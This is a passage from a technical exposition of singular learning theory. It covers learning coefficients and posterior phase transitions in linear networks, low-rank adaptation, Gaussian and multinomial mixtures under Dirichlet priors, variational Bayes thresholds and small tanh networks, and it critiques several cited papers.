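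A small step lowers the loss if a₁ and b₁ have the same sign and raises it if they have opposite signs. The coefficient 9.5 is correct for a network with a rank-2 truth, but the table uses it for a truth with a third component.

The size of the error can be worked out in this example. Suppose the two larger components are already in place, and use the expected loss. Integrating over the lengths and directions of a and b shows how much the third component raises the free energy above its value for a rank-2 truth:

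−log ∫₀¹ exp(−0.005·n·(1 − u²)) du.

This leaves out a slowly varying logarithmic factor related to the multiplicity. The next table compares that factor with the two quantities we equate to find the crossing.

| n | Loss from omitting the component, 0.005n | Complexity cost of including it, log n | Exact rise in free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.14 |
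| 900 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 2.03 |
| 1,457 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 4.59 |

At the supposed crossing, the exact rise is 2.6, far below both of the values that were supposed to be equal there. For large n the integral is about 100/n, so the rise is about log n − log 100. The coefficient of log n agrees with Δλ = 1, but the constant −log 100 ≈ −4.6 is as large in magnitude as log n is at n = 100. With this constant included, the two curves never cross, because x/2 is greater than log x for every positive x, where x = n/100. As with the merging wells, the local formulas predict a first-order transition that does not exist.

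The change is gradual. In the same calculation, the posterior for the strength of the third component has one peak at every sample size. The slope of the free energy against log n rises from 9.8 at n = 100 to 10.4 at n = 400 and 10.7 at n = 900, then settles at 10.5. It would be 9.5 for a rank-2 truth. A component's effect on the posterior depends on its strength times √n, so a component of strength σ begins to affect the posterior when n is of order 1/σ². This is 100 for the weakest component here and about 11 for the one of strength 0.3.

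Lower-rank solutions are still phases in two senses. First, each is a true minimum of the smaller model with just enough hidden units to represent it, so the crossings in the table of separate models remain valid. Second, inside the larger network, "rank 2" describes the range of sample sizes over which the posterior behaves as it would if the true distribution had rank 2. At a fixed n, the network enters this regime as σ falls toward zero, but λ jumps from 10.5 to 9.5 only at σ = 0. This resembles a second-order transition driven by the true distribution. Two regions of parameter space do not compete for posterior mass, so a critical sample size computed from the two local free energies has no meaning here.

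### The singular BIC

Scoring a model of rank i properly requires λ, which depends on the unknown true rank. Drton and Plummer point out that λ is not a continuous function of the true distribution, so plugging in an estimate of the true rank fails to capture the marginal likelihood at or near the singularities. Averaging λ over the posterior of the rank-i model gives BIC again, because matrices of rank below i have probability zero within that model and the average is always the coefficient for rank i.

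Their solution, the singular BIC or sBIC, averages over the smaller models too. Let Pᵢ be the highest likelihood that a matrix of rank at most i attains on the data, and let λᵢⱼ and mᵢⱼ be the coefficient and multiplicity of the rank-i model for a true rank of j. Each j gives a candidate for the marginal likelihood of model i:

Lᵢⱼ = Pᵢ · (log n)^(mᵢⱼ − 1) / n^(λᵢⱼ).

The score Lᵢ is a weighted average of these candidates, where each weight is the score Lⱼ of the smaller model:

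Lᵢ = Σ Lᵢⱼ·Lⱼ / Σ Lⱼ, with both sums over j ≤ i.

The unknown Lᵢ appears on both sides, but the equations can now be solved one at a time in order of increasing rank. The smallest model has only one candidate, so its score is its ordinary BIC value. The equation for the next model is then quadratic in its score, and Drton and Plummer show that it has exactly one positive solution. The same step is repeated for each higher rank. They present the equations as a heuristic, then prove under stated assumptions that the result differs from the log marginal likelihood by a bounded amount and selects the smallest true model as n grows. The penalty is never larger than BIC's.

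For the invented 5 × 5 matrix at n = 3,000, with expected losses in place of the maximised likelihoods, BIC gives odds of about 150 to 1 for rank 2 over rank 3, while the singular BIC gives odds of about 12 to 1 for rank 3. The rank-2 model scores so much better than the smaller models that almost all the weight on submodels falls on j = 2, and the penalty on the rank-3 model in the candidate L₃₂ is only 9.5 log n instead of 10.5 log n. Rank 3 overtakes rank 2 at n ≈ 2,015 with the singular BIC and at n ≈ 4,170 with BIC.

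Both figures only approximate the crossing because they omit the bounded remainder. That remainder includes the constant 2 log 0.1 ≈ −4.6 from the previous section. This constant is part of the rank-3 model's free energy whether or not the analyst considers other ranks. Adding only this constant to the BIC calculation moves the crossing to about 3,100. The remaining constants depend on the prior. For a weak component, a criterion can have the correct coefficient and still misplace the crossing by a thousand data points.

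### More layers

A deep linear network multiplies D weight matrices instead of two. It represents no more functions than a single matrix of the same width, but the set of parameters that gives a particular function is more complicated. In 2024 Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of such networks with any number of layers and any widths. If all layers have width d and the true matrix has rank r, it reduces to

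λ = ½r(2d − r) + [(D + 1)q² + a(D − a)] / (4D),

where q = d − r and a is the remainder when q is divided by D. The multiplicity is a(D − a) + 1. For D = 1 the formula gives d²/2, the regular value, and for D = 2 it agrees with the table of cases above.

For a 5 × 5 truth equal to zero, λ is 12.5 with one matrix, 9.5 with two, 8.5 with three, 8 with four and 7.5 with five or more. For a truth of full rank, λ is 12.5 at any depth. Adding layers therefore increases the difference in λ between low-rank and full-rank functions, and a deep network's prior puts relatively more mass near low-rank functions. The saddle objection applies here too, so the larger difference does not by itself imply a sharp transition.

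Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use these networks to test samplers because the exact answer is available. They start each sampler at an exact minimum, so the definition of the local coefficient applies. They then sample near that point from a tempered posterior with inverse temperature β proportional to 1/log n, and estimate λ as nβ times the average rise in the empirical loss. They use two kinds of starting point. "Special" points have the smallest available coefficient, which Aoyagi's formula gives. "Generic" points are less degenerate, and they find the coefficients there by solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits these tests to networks of about 10,000 weights. The tests at special points use networks of up to about 100 million weights.

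The two kinds of point differ in the 5 × 5 network with three hidden units and a zero truth. Near a solution with A = 0 and a typical B, 15 conditions keep the output at zero, and the local coefficient is 7.5. All the families of solutions meet at A = B = 0, where the local coefficient takes its minimum value, 6.5.

All five samplers use gradients computed on small batches of data. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds random noise to each gradient step. Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but a substantial share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that rescale the steps for each weight, one based on the RMSProp optimiser and one on Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated λ at special points. The two rescaled versions overestimated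 λ at generic points.

No existing convergence theorem covers these results. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a D-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2D in the weights, so its gradient grows faster than the standard theorems allow. The benchmark supports local estimates near a known solution but does not test whether a sampler can move between solutions, as it would need to in an experiment on phase transitions.

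### Estimated coefficients and a tempered posterior

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, measured how the estimated learning coefficient λ changes with rank. The networks had 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, with 20 values of r from 1 to 100. For each r, Lakkapragada generated 500 data points that such a network could reproduce, trained a new network on them and ran plain SGLD for 2,000 steps, repeating this ten times. If the true map has rank r, the formula gives λ = ½r(200 − r) = −0.5r² + 100r. The curve fitted to the estimates was −0.429r² + 87.342r.

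Lakkapragada describes this as a clean match. The curve does have the right shape, with its peak at or near full rank, but its values are consistently too low. At r = 50 the two fitted terms give 3,295, about 12 percent below the predicted 3,750, and at r = 100 they give 4,444, about 11 percent below the predicted 5,000. Possible causes include the sampler's settings and the use of only 500 data points for a function with up to 10,000 free entries. Because the network always has as many hidden units as the truth has rank, the experiment tests only the regular case, where λ is half the dimension. It doesn't test the reduction in λ for overfitted models, where the theory departs from a dimension count.

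Sean Plummer (2026; not Martyn Plummer of the singular BIC) varied the inverse temperature β instead, in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*. The model had 8 predictors, 6 responses and 200 data points, and the true and fitted ranks were both 2. Plummer drew posterior samples with NUTS at seven values of β from 0.25 to 2 and measured the singular fluctuation, which is half the sum over data points of the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. Watanabe's theory relates this quantity to the gap between training and test error. Plummer also tracked a smooth version of the rank, the square of the sum of the singular values of BA divided by the sum of their squares.

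Both the fluctuation and the variance of this effective rank fell smoothly as β rose, with no peak. A transition would typically produce a peak, as in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, but the network in this experiment had no lower or higher rank to move to. A smooth decline is expected when a network already has the right rank.

The paper's main identity, that the singular fluctuation equals half the curvature of the free energy in β, is also doubtful. Its proof replaces the variance of the total log-likelihood with the sum of the variances for each data point. The two are equal only if the data points' log-likelihoods are uncorrelated under the posterior. For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the sum approaches 1 as n grows, while the variance of the total is ½. This does not affect the measured curves, but they do not directly show the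 free energy's curvature.

### Low-rank updates inside a larger network

Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune a large neural network, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a low-rank update BA, giving W + BA. The update has the same form as reduced-rank regression, which suggests that the same coefficient applies, and Ferry and colleagues show when it does.

They assume that the network has one output, that its response to a small update is exactly linear, and that some update reproduces the truth. The change in output is then the sum of the entries of BA, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of a feature matrix, which is the product of the signal entering the layer and the sensitivity of the output to the layer. If every direction of the update affects the output for some inputs, the excess loss is within constant factors of the squared error in BA, and Aoyagi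 and Watanabe's coefficient carries over. This condition only needs to hold for directions of rank at most H + r, because a candidate update differs from the true one by a matrix of at most that rank.

If such an invisible direction exists, several different updates fit equally well, and they may have different ranks. The coefficient at the true update then need not be the coefficient of the model. Suppose a 5 × 5 update has three hidden units, and the true update has rank 1 and is invisible to the network. The formula for fully visible updates gives λ = 8, while counting only the visible conditions gives 7.5 at the true update. But the zero update fits just as well and has a coefficient of at most 6.5, so the posterior concentrates near solutions of a different rank from the true one. This is a Type-B comparison, a selection between phases of equal loss, and the rest of the pretrained network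 determines which phases are compared.

In experiments on multilayer perceptrons and transformers, Ferry and colleagues report that the visible directions vary strongly from layer to layer. They also find that the feature covariance can be degenerate overall but not in the low-rank directions that matter for adaptation. If the linear approximation holds, the classical coefficient may therefore apply more often than the degeneracy of the full covariance suggests.

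### Weight decay and depth

The transitions so far depend on the amount of data or on the true matrix. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, the setting γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A simplified version of the paper's argument shows why the order of the transition changes with depth. It replaces every weight matrix with the same number b. For D weight matrices the loss is then, up to a constant,

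c₀·b^(2D) − c₁·b^D + γ·c₂·b²,

where c₀ and c₂ are positive and c₁ is proportional to the correlation between input and output. With D = 1 the penalty and the fit are both quadratic, so the best b changes smoothly with γ. With D = 2, one hidden layer, the middle term and the penalty are both multiples of b². Their sum changes sign when the penalty exactly balances the signal, and the minimum moves away from zero continuously, as the square root of the distance from the critical γ. With D of 3 or more, the penalty dominates near b = 0, so zero is always a local minimum. The best solution then jumps from zero to a distant value, a first-order transition. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the minimum loss itself jumps.

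In the paper's training runs, a network with one hidden layer was initialized near zero, and its loss plateaued for a long time before falling steadily. A deeper network's loss rose slowly and then dropped sharply, as it would if noise had to carry the weights over a barrier.

Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but these results do not transfer directly to a Bayesian posterior. The paper keeps γ fixed while the temperature goes to zero. In that limit only the minimum of the penalised loss matters, and the volume around it, and therefore the learning coefficient, has no effect. In a posterior with a fixed prior, the penalty per data point falls like 1/n. Consider a chain of single weights with unit-variance Gaussian priors, unit noise and a true slope σ. With two weights, zero is a peak of the posterior density only while n is below 1/σ, and a saddle after that. With three weights,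 zero remains a local peak for every n, as the depth result would suggest, but the barrier around it is only about 1/(2n²σ²) in the log posterior, which is 0.005 for σ = 0.1 and n = 100. An optimiser that follows the gradient from zero may need noise to leave, but a barrier this low has almost no effect on where the posterior mass lies.

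## How many components a Gaussian mixture uses

A linear network can silence a spare hidden unit in several ways, and the volume around each way determines its learning coefficient. Gaussian mixtures have a similar redundancy, but in a mixture the prior on the weights also affects where the posterior mass goes. The smallest example combines two normal distributions with unit variance. It gives a data point x the density

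a·N(x; μ₁, 1) + (1 − a)·N(x; μ₂, 1),

where N(x; μ, 1) is the normal density with mean μ and variance 1, and the weight a lies between 0 and 1. If the data come from a single normal distribution with mean 0, this model is overfitted by one component.

### Empty and coinciding components

The mixture can reproduce the truth in two ways. One component can have weight zero while the other has mean 0, or both components can have mean 0, in which case the weight makes no difference. Yamazaki (2012), in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy*, describes the resulting set of true parameters as three connected pieces:

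```
a = 1   --------+--------    μ₁ = 0, any μ₂   (second component empty)
                |
                |            μ₁ = μ₂ = 0, any a   (components coincide)
                |
a = 0   --------+--------    μ₂ = 0, any μ₁   (first component empty)
```

In three dimensions the two horizontal lines are perpendicular, because one runs along μ₂ and the other along μ₁. The points where the pieces meet are singularities.

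To find the learning coefficient, we need to know how fast the loss rises away from this set. The ratio of N(x; μ, 1) to N(x; 0, 1) is exp(μx − μ²/2), which equals the sum of μᵏHₖ(x)/k! over all k ≥ 0, where the Hₖ are the Hermite polynomials. These are uncorrelated under the true distribution, and Hₖ has variance k! for k ≥ 1. For a mixture, the average Mₖ = aμ₁ᵏ + (1 − a)μ₂ᵏ replaces μᵏ. Close to the truth, the excess loss K is half the mean square of the relative error in the density, so

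K ≈ M₁²/2 + M₂²/4 + M₃²/12 + …

Let m be the mean of the mixture and t the distance μ₁ − μ₂. When m is zero, M₂ = a(1 − a)t², which is the extra variance that comes from separating the two means. Keeping the leading terms,

K ≈ ½m² + ¼a²(1 − a)²t⁴.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives two rules for finding λ when functions depend on separate parameters. In a sum the coefficients add, and in a product the smallest one counts. The term m² contributes ½. In the product, a² has coefficient ½ and t⁴ has coefficient ¼, so the product contributes ¼. With a flat prior on the weight, λ is therefore ¾ with multiplicity 1, compared with 3/2 for half the parameter count.

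On the horizontal lines, away from the crossings, t is not small and the loss rises quadratically in two directions, so the coefficient is 1. With a flat prior, the posterior therefore concentrates on coinciding components rather than on an empty component.

The Gaussian mixture does not strictly satisfy the conditions of Watanabe's theorem. In Yamazaki's example, the model mixes N(2, 1) and N(0, 1), and the truth is N(0, 1). The power series of K in the weight of the first component has a radius of convergence of zero, so K is not analytic at the truth. Drton and Plummer note that analytic bounds on the log-likelihood ratio extend the theorem to normal mixtures with a known common variance.

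They also test the coefficient by simulation, with a uniform prior on the weight and independent normal priors with standard deviation 4 on the means. For each of six sample sizes from 50 to 100, they generate 200 datasets and estimate each marginal likelihood with ten million draws from the prior. They then plot twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the likelihood of the truth, against log n, which should give a slope of −2λ. The slope is about −1.62 for data from a single normal distribution, compared with −1.5 in theory, and −2.98 for data from two components with means −2 and 2, compared with −3. The agreement is good, but log n changes by only 0.69 over this range, so the experiment cannot test the coefficient very precisely.

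### How much data reveals a second component

Now suppose the true distribution has two components, with equal weights and means a distance δ apart. The best single normal distribution sits halfway between them. Its mean is correct, but its variance is too small by a(1 − a)δ² = δ²/4, so its excess loss is about ¼(δ²/4)² = δ⁴/64. Because this loss shrinks as the fourth power of δ, nearby components are very hard to detect.

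An analyst could fit a one-component model (λ = ½) and a two-component model (λ = 3/2) separately and compare their free energies. These values of λ follow because a model with exactly the right number of components is regular at the truth. The asymptotic formula therefore gives a critical sample size that solves n/log n = 1/ΔL, where ΔL is the loss of the single normal distribution. The table uses the exact loss, computed by numerical integration. Its last column replaces ½ with ¾, for reasons explained below.

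| Distance δ | δ⁴/64 | Exact loss | Critical n, two separate models | Critical n, λ = ¾ for one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.163 | 18 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.0156 | 0.0136 | 450 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 0.000977 | 0.000939 | 9,790 | 7,080 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000610 | 0.0000604 | 202,000 | 148,000 |

Approximating the loss as δ⁴/64 gives a critical sample size of 380 instead of 450 at δ = 1, and 9,360 instead of 9,790 at δ = 0.5. Below δ = 1, halving the distance multiplies the critical sample size by about 20. Unequal weights also raise it. If the smaller component holds 10% of the data at δ = 1, the loss is about 0.002 and the formula gives a critical sample size of several thousand.

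The critical sample sizes in the table are still too high, because using 3/2 treats the weight as a parameter the data can determine. If the weight changes from ½ to ¼ while the mean and the extra variance stay at their true values, only the third moment M₃ differs appreciably from the truth, and the loss rises by about δ⁶/576. At δ = 0.5, the expected log-likelihood ratio against the wrong weight reaches 1 only at n ≈ 37,000. Near the critical sample size in the table, almost any weight fits equally well, so there are far more good two-component solutions than the regular formula implies.

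We can estimate the size of this effect by integrating the expansion of K through the third moment. With Drton and Plummer's priors and the expected loss, the two models have equal free energy at roughly n = 3,000 for δ = 0.5, less than a third of the value in the table. For δ = 1 the same calculation gives roughly 200 instead of 450, though the expansion is less accurate at that distance. A prior on the means ten times as wide also delays the transition, because it raises the free energy of the two-component model by log 10 ≈ 2.3 relative to the one-component model.

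### The same question inside one overfitted model

An analyst can also fit the two-component model alone and check whether the posterior concentrates on one-component or two-component solutions. The one-component description is then a special case of the larger model, where its coefficient is ¾ instead of ½. The gap between its coefficient and that of the two-component solution shrinks from 1 to ¾, so the formula predicts an earlier transition, as the last column of the table shows.

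With the mean and weight at their best values, the loss near t = 0 is

¼(a(1 − a)t² − δ²/4)²,

which falls as t moves away from zero in either direction. The coinciding solution is therefore a saddle, like the lower-rank solutions of linear networks, and the column for λ = ¾ does not describe a first-order transition.

The posterior changes gradually instead. One way to track the change is to compute the probability that the fitted extra variance, a(1 − a)t², is less than half its true value. For δ = 0.5 and a flat prior, the expansion through the third moment gives the following probabilities.

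| n | Posterior share with less than half the true extra variance |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 44% |
| 4,096 | 19% |
| 9,216 | 4% |

To leading order, the change depends on δ²√n, so a mixture with half the distance passes through the same stages at sixteen times the sample size. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC is designed for comparing separate models and does not make this gradual change sharp.

### A Dirichlet prior on the weights

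If the data again come from a single normal distribution, every solution in the drawing has the same loss, so volume alone determines where the posterior concentrates. For two components, the density of a symmetric Dirichlet prior on the weights is proportional to (a(1 − a))^(η−1), where the analyst chooses η > 0. The prior is flat at η = 1. Smaller values put more mass near a = 0 and a = 1, and larger values put more near a = 1/2.

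This prior changes the coefficient of a² near a = 0 from ½ to η/2. The sum and product rules then give

λ = ½ + min(η/2, ¼).

Yamazaki states this result for a mixture of two binomial distributions when the truth is a single binomial distribution with a success probability strictly between 0 and 1. The coefficient is (1 + η)/2 for η up to ½ and ¾ for larger η. The multiplicity is 2 at η = ½ and 1 otherwise. When η is below ½, the posterior converges to the horizontal lines of the drawing, and the weight of the spare component goes to zero. When η is above ½, the posterior converges to the vertical segment, so both components keep positive weight and their success probabilities converge to the same value. At η = ½, the posterior concentrates around the two crossings.

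The proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes b₁² + a²b₂⁴, up to constant factors, where b₁ plays the role of m and b₂ the role of t. Yamazaki then substitutes a = v₁v₂, b₁ = u₁²v₁ and b₂ = u₁. This turns the loss into v₁²u₁⁴ times a positive factor, and the volume element contributes u₁²v₁. With the prior's factor v₁^(η−1), these exponents give two candidate coefficients, ¾ from u₁ and (1 + η)/2 from v₁, and λ is the smaller.

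The Gaussian formula also shows what happens to the weight itself. If we integrate the posterior over m and t, the quartic term leaves a factor (a(1 − a))^(−1/2). With the prior, the posterior density of the weight becomes proportional to

(a(1 − a))^(η − 3/2).

For η above ½, this density is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to η − ½. As η falls toward ½, its mass shifts continuously toward a = 0 and a = 1. At η = ½ the integral of the density diverges at both ends, and the posterior starts to favor emptying one component. Sampling noise does not change this density to leading order, because it enters through a(1 − a)t² and contributes the same factor for every weight a.

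So the threshold is hard to see in the weights. In the limit of large n, the Beta distribution gives the following probabilities that one of the two components has a weight below 5%.

| η | Probability that a component has weight below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 4% |

All three values of η are in the phase where components coincide. At η = 0.6, an analyst who drops components with less than 5% of the weight would still report a single component in three quarters of the posterior draws.

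These comparisons also need a lot of data. At η = 1, the posterior odds of coinciding components over an empty one grow like n^(1/4), so a tenfold increase in the odds takes 10,000 times as much data. At η = 0.1, the odds of an empty component over coinciding ones grow like n^(0.2), and a tenfold increase takes 100,000 times as much. Both are Type-B comparisons, like the one-parameter wells of equal loss.

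### More parameters per component

The threshold rises with the number of free parameters in each component. Suppose each component has d free parameters, and the loss again grows quadratically in the average parameter and with the fourth power of the distance between the two components. The coefficient is then d/2 + d/4 when the components coincide and d/2 + η/2 when one is empty, so the two are equal at the threshold η = d/2.

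Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, prove this for multinomial distributions, which count how often each of L categories occurs in a fixed number of trials. Each component has L − 1 free probabilities. If the model has two components, the truth has one and every category has positive probability, then

λ = (L − 1)/2 + min(η/2, (L − 1)/4).

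The threshold is η = (L − 1)/2, and the multiplicity there is 2. For L = 2, the formula agrees with Yamazaki's binomial result. The table shows the effect of a flat prior on the weight.

| Categories L | Threshold for η | λ at η = 1 | Multiplicity | Spare component at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ | ¾ | 1 | coincides |
| 3 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | at the threshold |
| 4 | 3/2 | 2 | 1 | empties |
| 10 | 9/2 | 5 | 1 | empties |

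The same prior therefore has opposite effects on models with few and many categories. In document clustering, for example, each category is a word. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives a threshold of 499.5, so nearly any η an analyst would choose empties the spare component.

The paper's later discussion of the phase transition contains an error. It gives the free energy below the threshold as (η/2) log n, up to the entropy term, and the free energy above it as ¾(L − 1) log n. These do not match at the threshold η = (L − 1)/2, where the first coefficient is (L − 1)/4. The first coefficient is missing the term (L − 1)/2, which the paper's main theorem includes. Adding it makes the coefficient continuous in η, with a kink at the threshold. The last line of the proof also has ¼ where the theorem has (L − 1)/4.

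Yamazaki proves that models with several redundant components have at least two phases. The posterior empties all the redundant components when η is small and uses them all when η is sufficiently large. The proof relies on upper bounds for λ, which change form at η = d. In the binomial case d is 1, while the exact threshold is ½, so these bounds do not locate the transition.

A 2011 theorem by Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen covers a wide class of mixtures with any fixed number of spare components. Let d be the number of parameters in each component. Under regularity conditions, if every Dirichlet parameter is below d/2, the total posterior weight of the spare components tends to zero. If every parameter is above d/2, at least one spare component keeps a weight that does not vanish, so two or more components together fit a single true component. These results agree with the thresholds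 above. For a univariate normal component with unknown mean and variance, d = 2, so a flat Dirichlet prior is exactly at the threshold. A ten-dimensional normal component with a free covariance matrix has 65 parameters, so its threshold is 32.5.

### The variational posterior has a different threshold

Many programs that fit mixtures use variational Bayes instead of sampling from the posterior. Variational Bayes approximates the joint posterior of the parameters and the component labels (which component produced each data point). The approximation is a product of one distribution for the labels and one for the parameters, and the algorithm searches for the product with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior. The variational free energy is the exact free energy plus this smallest divergence, so it is never lower than the exact free energy.

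Kariya and Watanabe (2019), in *Testing Homogeneity for Normal Mixture Models*, study the variational free energy for testing whether data come from one normal distribution or two. In their model one component is fixed at N(0, 1), the other is N(b, 1), and the weight has a symmetric Dirichlet prior. Under the null hypothesis that all data come from N(0, 1), let n₁ be the expected number of data points assigned to the second component. If n₁ is a fixed fraction of n, the variational free energy exceeds that of the null model by log n to leading order. If the fraction tends to zero, the excess is

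η log(n/n₁) + log n₁ = η log n + (1 − η) log n₁,

up to a bounded random term. For η below 1 the expression is smallest when n₁ stays bounded, so the second component empties. For η above 1 it is smallest when n₁ grows in proportion to n. The threshold that follows is η = 1.

The exact threshold for this model is also 1. With one mean fixed, the loss near the truth is about ½a²b². The weight gives η/2 and the mean gives ½, so λ = min(η/2, ½). The variational coefficient, min(η, 1), is twice as large.

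The exact and variational thresholds no longer agree when both means are free, as in the mixture at the start of this section. Nearly all the data determine the additional mean in one phase, and a fixed share of them determine it in the other, so it adds ½ log n to the variational free energy in both. The variational threshold therefore stays at 1, but the exact threshold drops to ½.

| Model | Exact λ, empty | Exact λ, coinciding | Exact threshold | Variational, empty | Variational, coinciding | Variational threshold |
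|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean fixed | η/2 | ½ | 1 | η | 1 | 1 |
| Both means free | (1 + η)/2 | ¾ | ½ | ½ + η | 3/2 | 1 |

For η between ½ and 1, the exact posterior therefore keeps two coinciding components, while the variational posterior empties one. With d free parameters per component, the same count gives thresholds of d/2 for the exact posterior and (d + 1)/2 for the variational one.

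The difference arises because the variational approximation separates the labels from the parameters. When two components coincide, a change in the weight can offset a change in the distance between the means, leaving a large volume of good solutions under the exact posterior. The variational approximation fixes the assignment probabilities for every data point. Given these, the weight and both means are determined as in a regular model, and the coefficient is 3/2. Variational Bayes therefore penalizes coinciding components too heavily. Its optimum is also a single configuration, not a spread of weights like the Beta distribution above, so its output can switch abruptly at a value of η where the exact posterior changes little.

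### Interpreting the number of occupied components

An analyst who fits more components than necessary and counts those with appreciable weight should first compare η with d/2, or with (d + 1)/2 for variational Bayes. If η is well below this threshold, the count approaches the true number of components, given a correct model and enough data. If η is above it, the count can stay too high however much data there is, and the parameters of the occupied components, such as their means, are more informative than the count. Two components with almost the same mean and a poorly determined weight are usually one component represented twice.

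A low value of η also gives better estimates of the labels. Yamazaki measures the error per data point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label distribution to the estimated one. In the overfitted case, this error falls like (log n)/n instead of 1/n. For the binomial mixture, subtracting the relevant learning coefficients gives a coefficient of η/2 for (log n)/n when η is at most ½, and η − ¼ above that. At n = 1,000, the leading term summed over the dataset is about 5.2 for η = 1 and about 0.35 for η = 0.1. η has a much smaller effect on predicting new data points. The generalisation error is 0.75/n at η = 1 and 0.55/n at η = 0.1, compared with 0.5/n for a model with the right number of components.

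The sampler can also distort the count. Gibbs sampling for mixtures alternates between drawing the labels given the parameters and drawing the parameters given the labels. Yamazaki points out that the most probable combination of labels and parameters assigns every data point to one component, whatever the value of η. Yamazaki therefore argues that samples will mostly come from around the solutions with emptied components, even when the exact posterior favors coinciding components, and cites an experiment on a Gaussian mixture in which this happened.

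But the argument shows only where the joint distribution peaks, not where most of its mass lies. Only 2 of the 2ⁿ possible labelings put all the data in one component, and a chain that runs long enough visits all labelings in proportion to their posterior probability, as Yamazaki accepts in principle. In practice, the concern is that chains may move slowly between the two kinds of solution. A simple check is to start some chains with an empty component and others with two coinciding components of equal weight.

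An empty component is weak evidence that the data come from a single population. For two equal components, the asymptotic formula gives the smallest detectable distance between their means as about 0.8 standard deviations at n = 1,000 and 0.5 at n = 10,000. The corrected calculation gives somewhat smaller distances, but two populations whose means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation would still look like one at either sample size.

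Two occupied components, however, need not mean two populations. Suppose the data come from one normal distribution with variance 1.2, but the model fixes each component's variance at 1. A single component then has an excess loss of about 0.009. Two components with separate means remove nearly all of it, because the spread between the means supplies the missing variance. The asymptotic formula puts the transition to two components at fewer than 800 data points. When components have the wrong shape, as here, the number of occupied components can keep growing with more data even though there is only one population.

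## Counting hidden units in small tanh networks

A mixture with a spare component can give it zero weight or place it on top of another component. A spare hidden unit in a neural network can become useless in the same two ways, and in two more. The smallest network in which all four occur takes a single number x as input and computes

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H·tanh(b_Hx).

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Unit i has an incoming weight bᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, so a network with H units has 2H parameters. The observed output is f(x) plus Gaussian noise of unit variance, so the excess loss is half the mean squared error in f.

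### Four ways to be redundant

A unit adds nothing to the function if its outgoing weight is zero, or if its incoming weight is zero, because tanh(0) = 0. If two units have the same incoming weight, one unit with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace both. If their incoming weights are equal and opposite, the replacement has the difference of their outgoing weights. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) applies similar rules to networks with biases to find smaller networks that compute the same function. Its proof relies on a 1992 lemma by Sussmann, which implies that tanh units with different positive incoming weights are linearly independent. Therefore, without biases, a unit can't be redundant in any other way.

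Suppose the true function is zero. With one unit, the excess loss is ½a²·E[tanh²(bx)]. For b in a bounded range, the expectation lies between two positive multiples of b², so the loss behaves like a²b². This is the pair of crossing lines again, with λ = ½ and m = 2.

With two units there are more solutions. Each unit can be silent by itself, or the two can cancel, for instance with b₁ = b₂ and a₁ = −a₂. Near a typical cancelling pair, or a typical point where both outgoing weights are zero, the loss rises quadratically in two directions, which gives λ = 1. Points where both incoming weights are zero have a smaller coefficient. The power series of tanh gives

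f(x) = S₁·x − S₃·x³/3 + 2S₅·x⁵/15 − …, where S_k = Σ aᵢbᵢᵏ.

Around b₁ = b₂ = 0, with typical outgoing weights, S₁ changes linearly in one direction. In the direction that keeps S₁ at zero, S₃ grows as the cube of the incoming weights, so the loss grows as their sixth power. The learning coefficient is ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. Given enough data, the units are therefore silent in the posterior mainly because their incoming weights are small.

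### The coefficient for H units

The same power series gives the coefficient for any H. The function is close to zero when the sums S₁, S₃, S₅, … are all small, and only the first H sums matter because the later ones are combinations of them. Multiplying the outgoing weights by a Vandermonde matrix, whose entries are powers of the incoming weights, gives these sums. Miki Aoyagi has studied singularities of this type in a series of papers, and *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (2019) develops a method for calculating their coefficients.

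A rough count of volume leads to the formula. Suppose that all incoming weights are of size t, which restricts them to a fraction of about t^H of the prior. The sum S_k is then typically of size tᵏ. Bringing it below √ε, as a loss of ε requires, costs a further factor of √ε/tᵏ, unless tᵏ is already below √ε. If k of the sums still need such a factor, their exponents 1 + 3 + 5 + … add up to k², and the volume is about

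ε^(k/2) · t^(H − k²).

If k² is greater than H, smaller incoming weights increase the volume. If k² is less than H, larger ones do. The best compromise leaves i sums to be cancelled, where i is the integer part of √H, and has t = ε^(1/(4i+2)). The exponent of ε is then

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

If H is a perfect square, a range of t gives the same volume to leading order, which adds a logarithm and makes m = 2.

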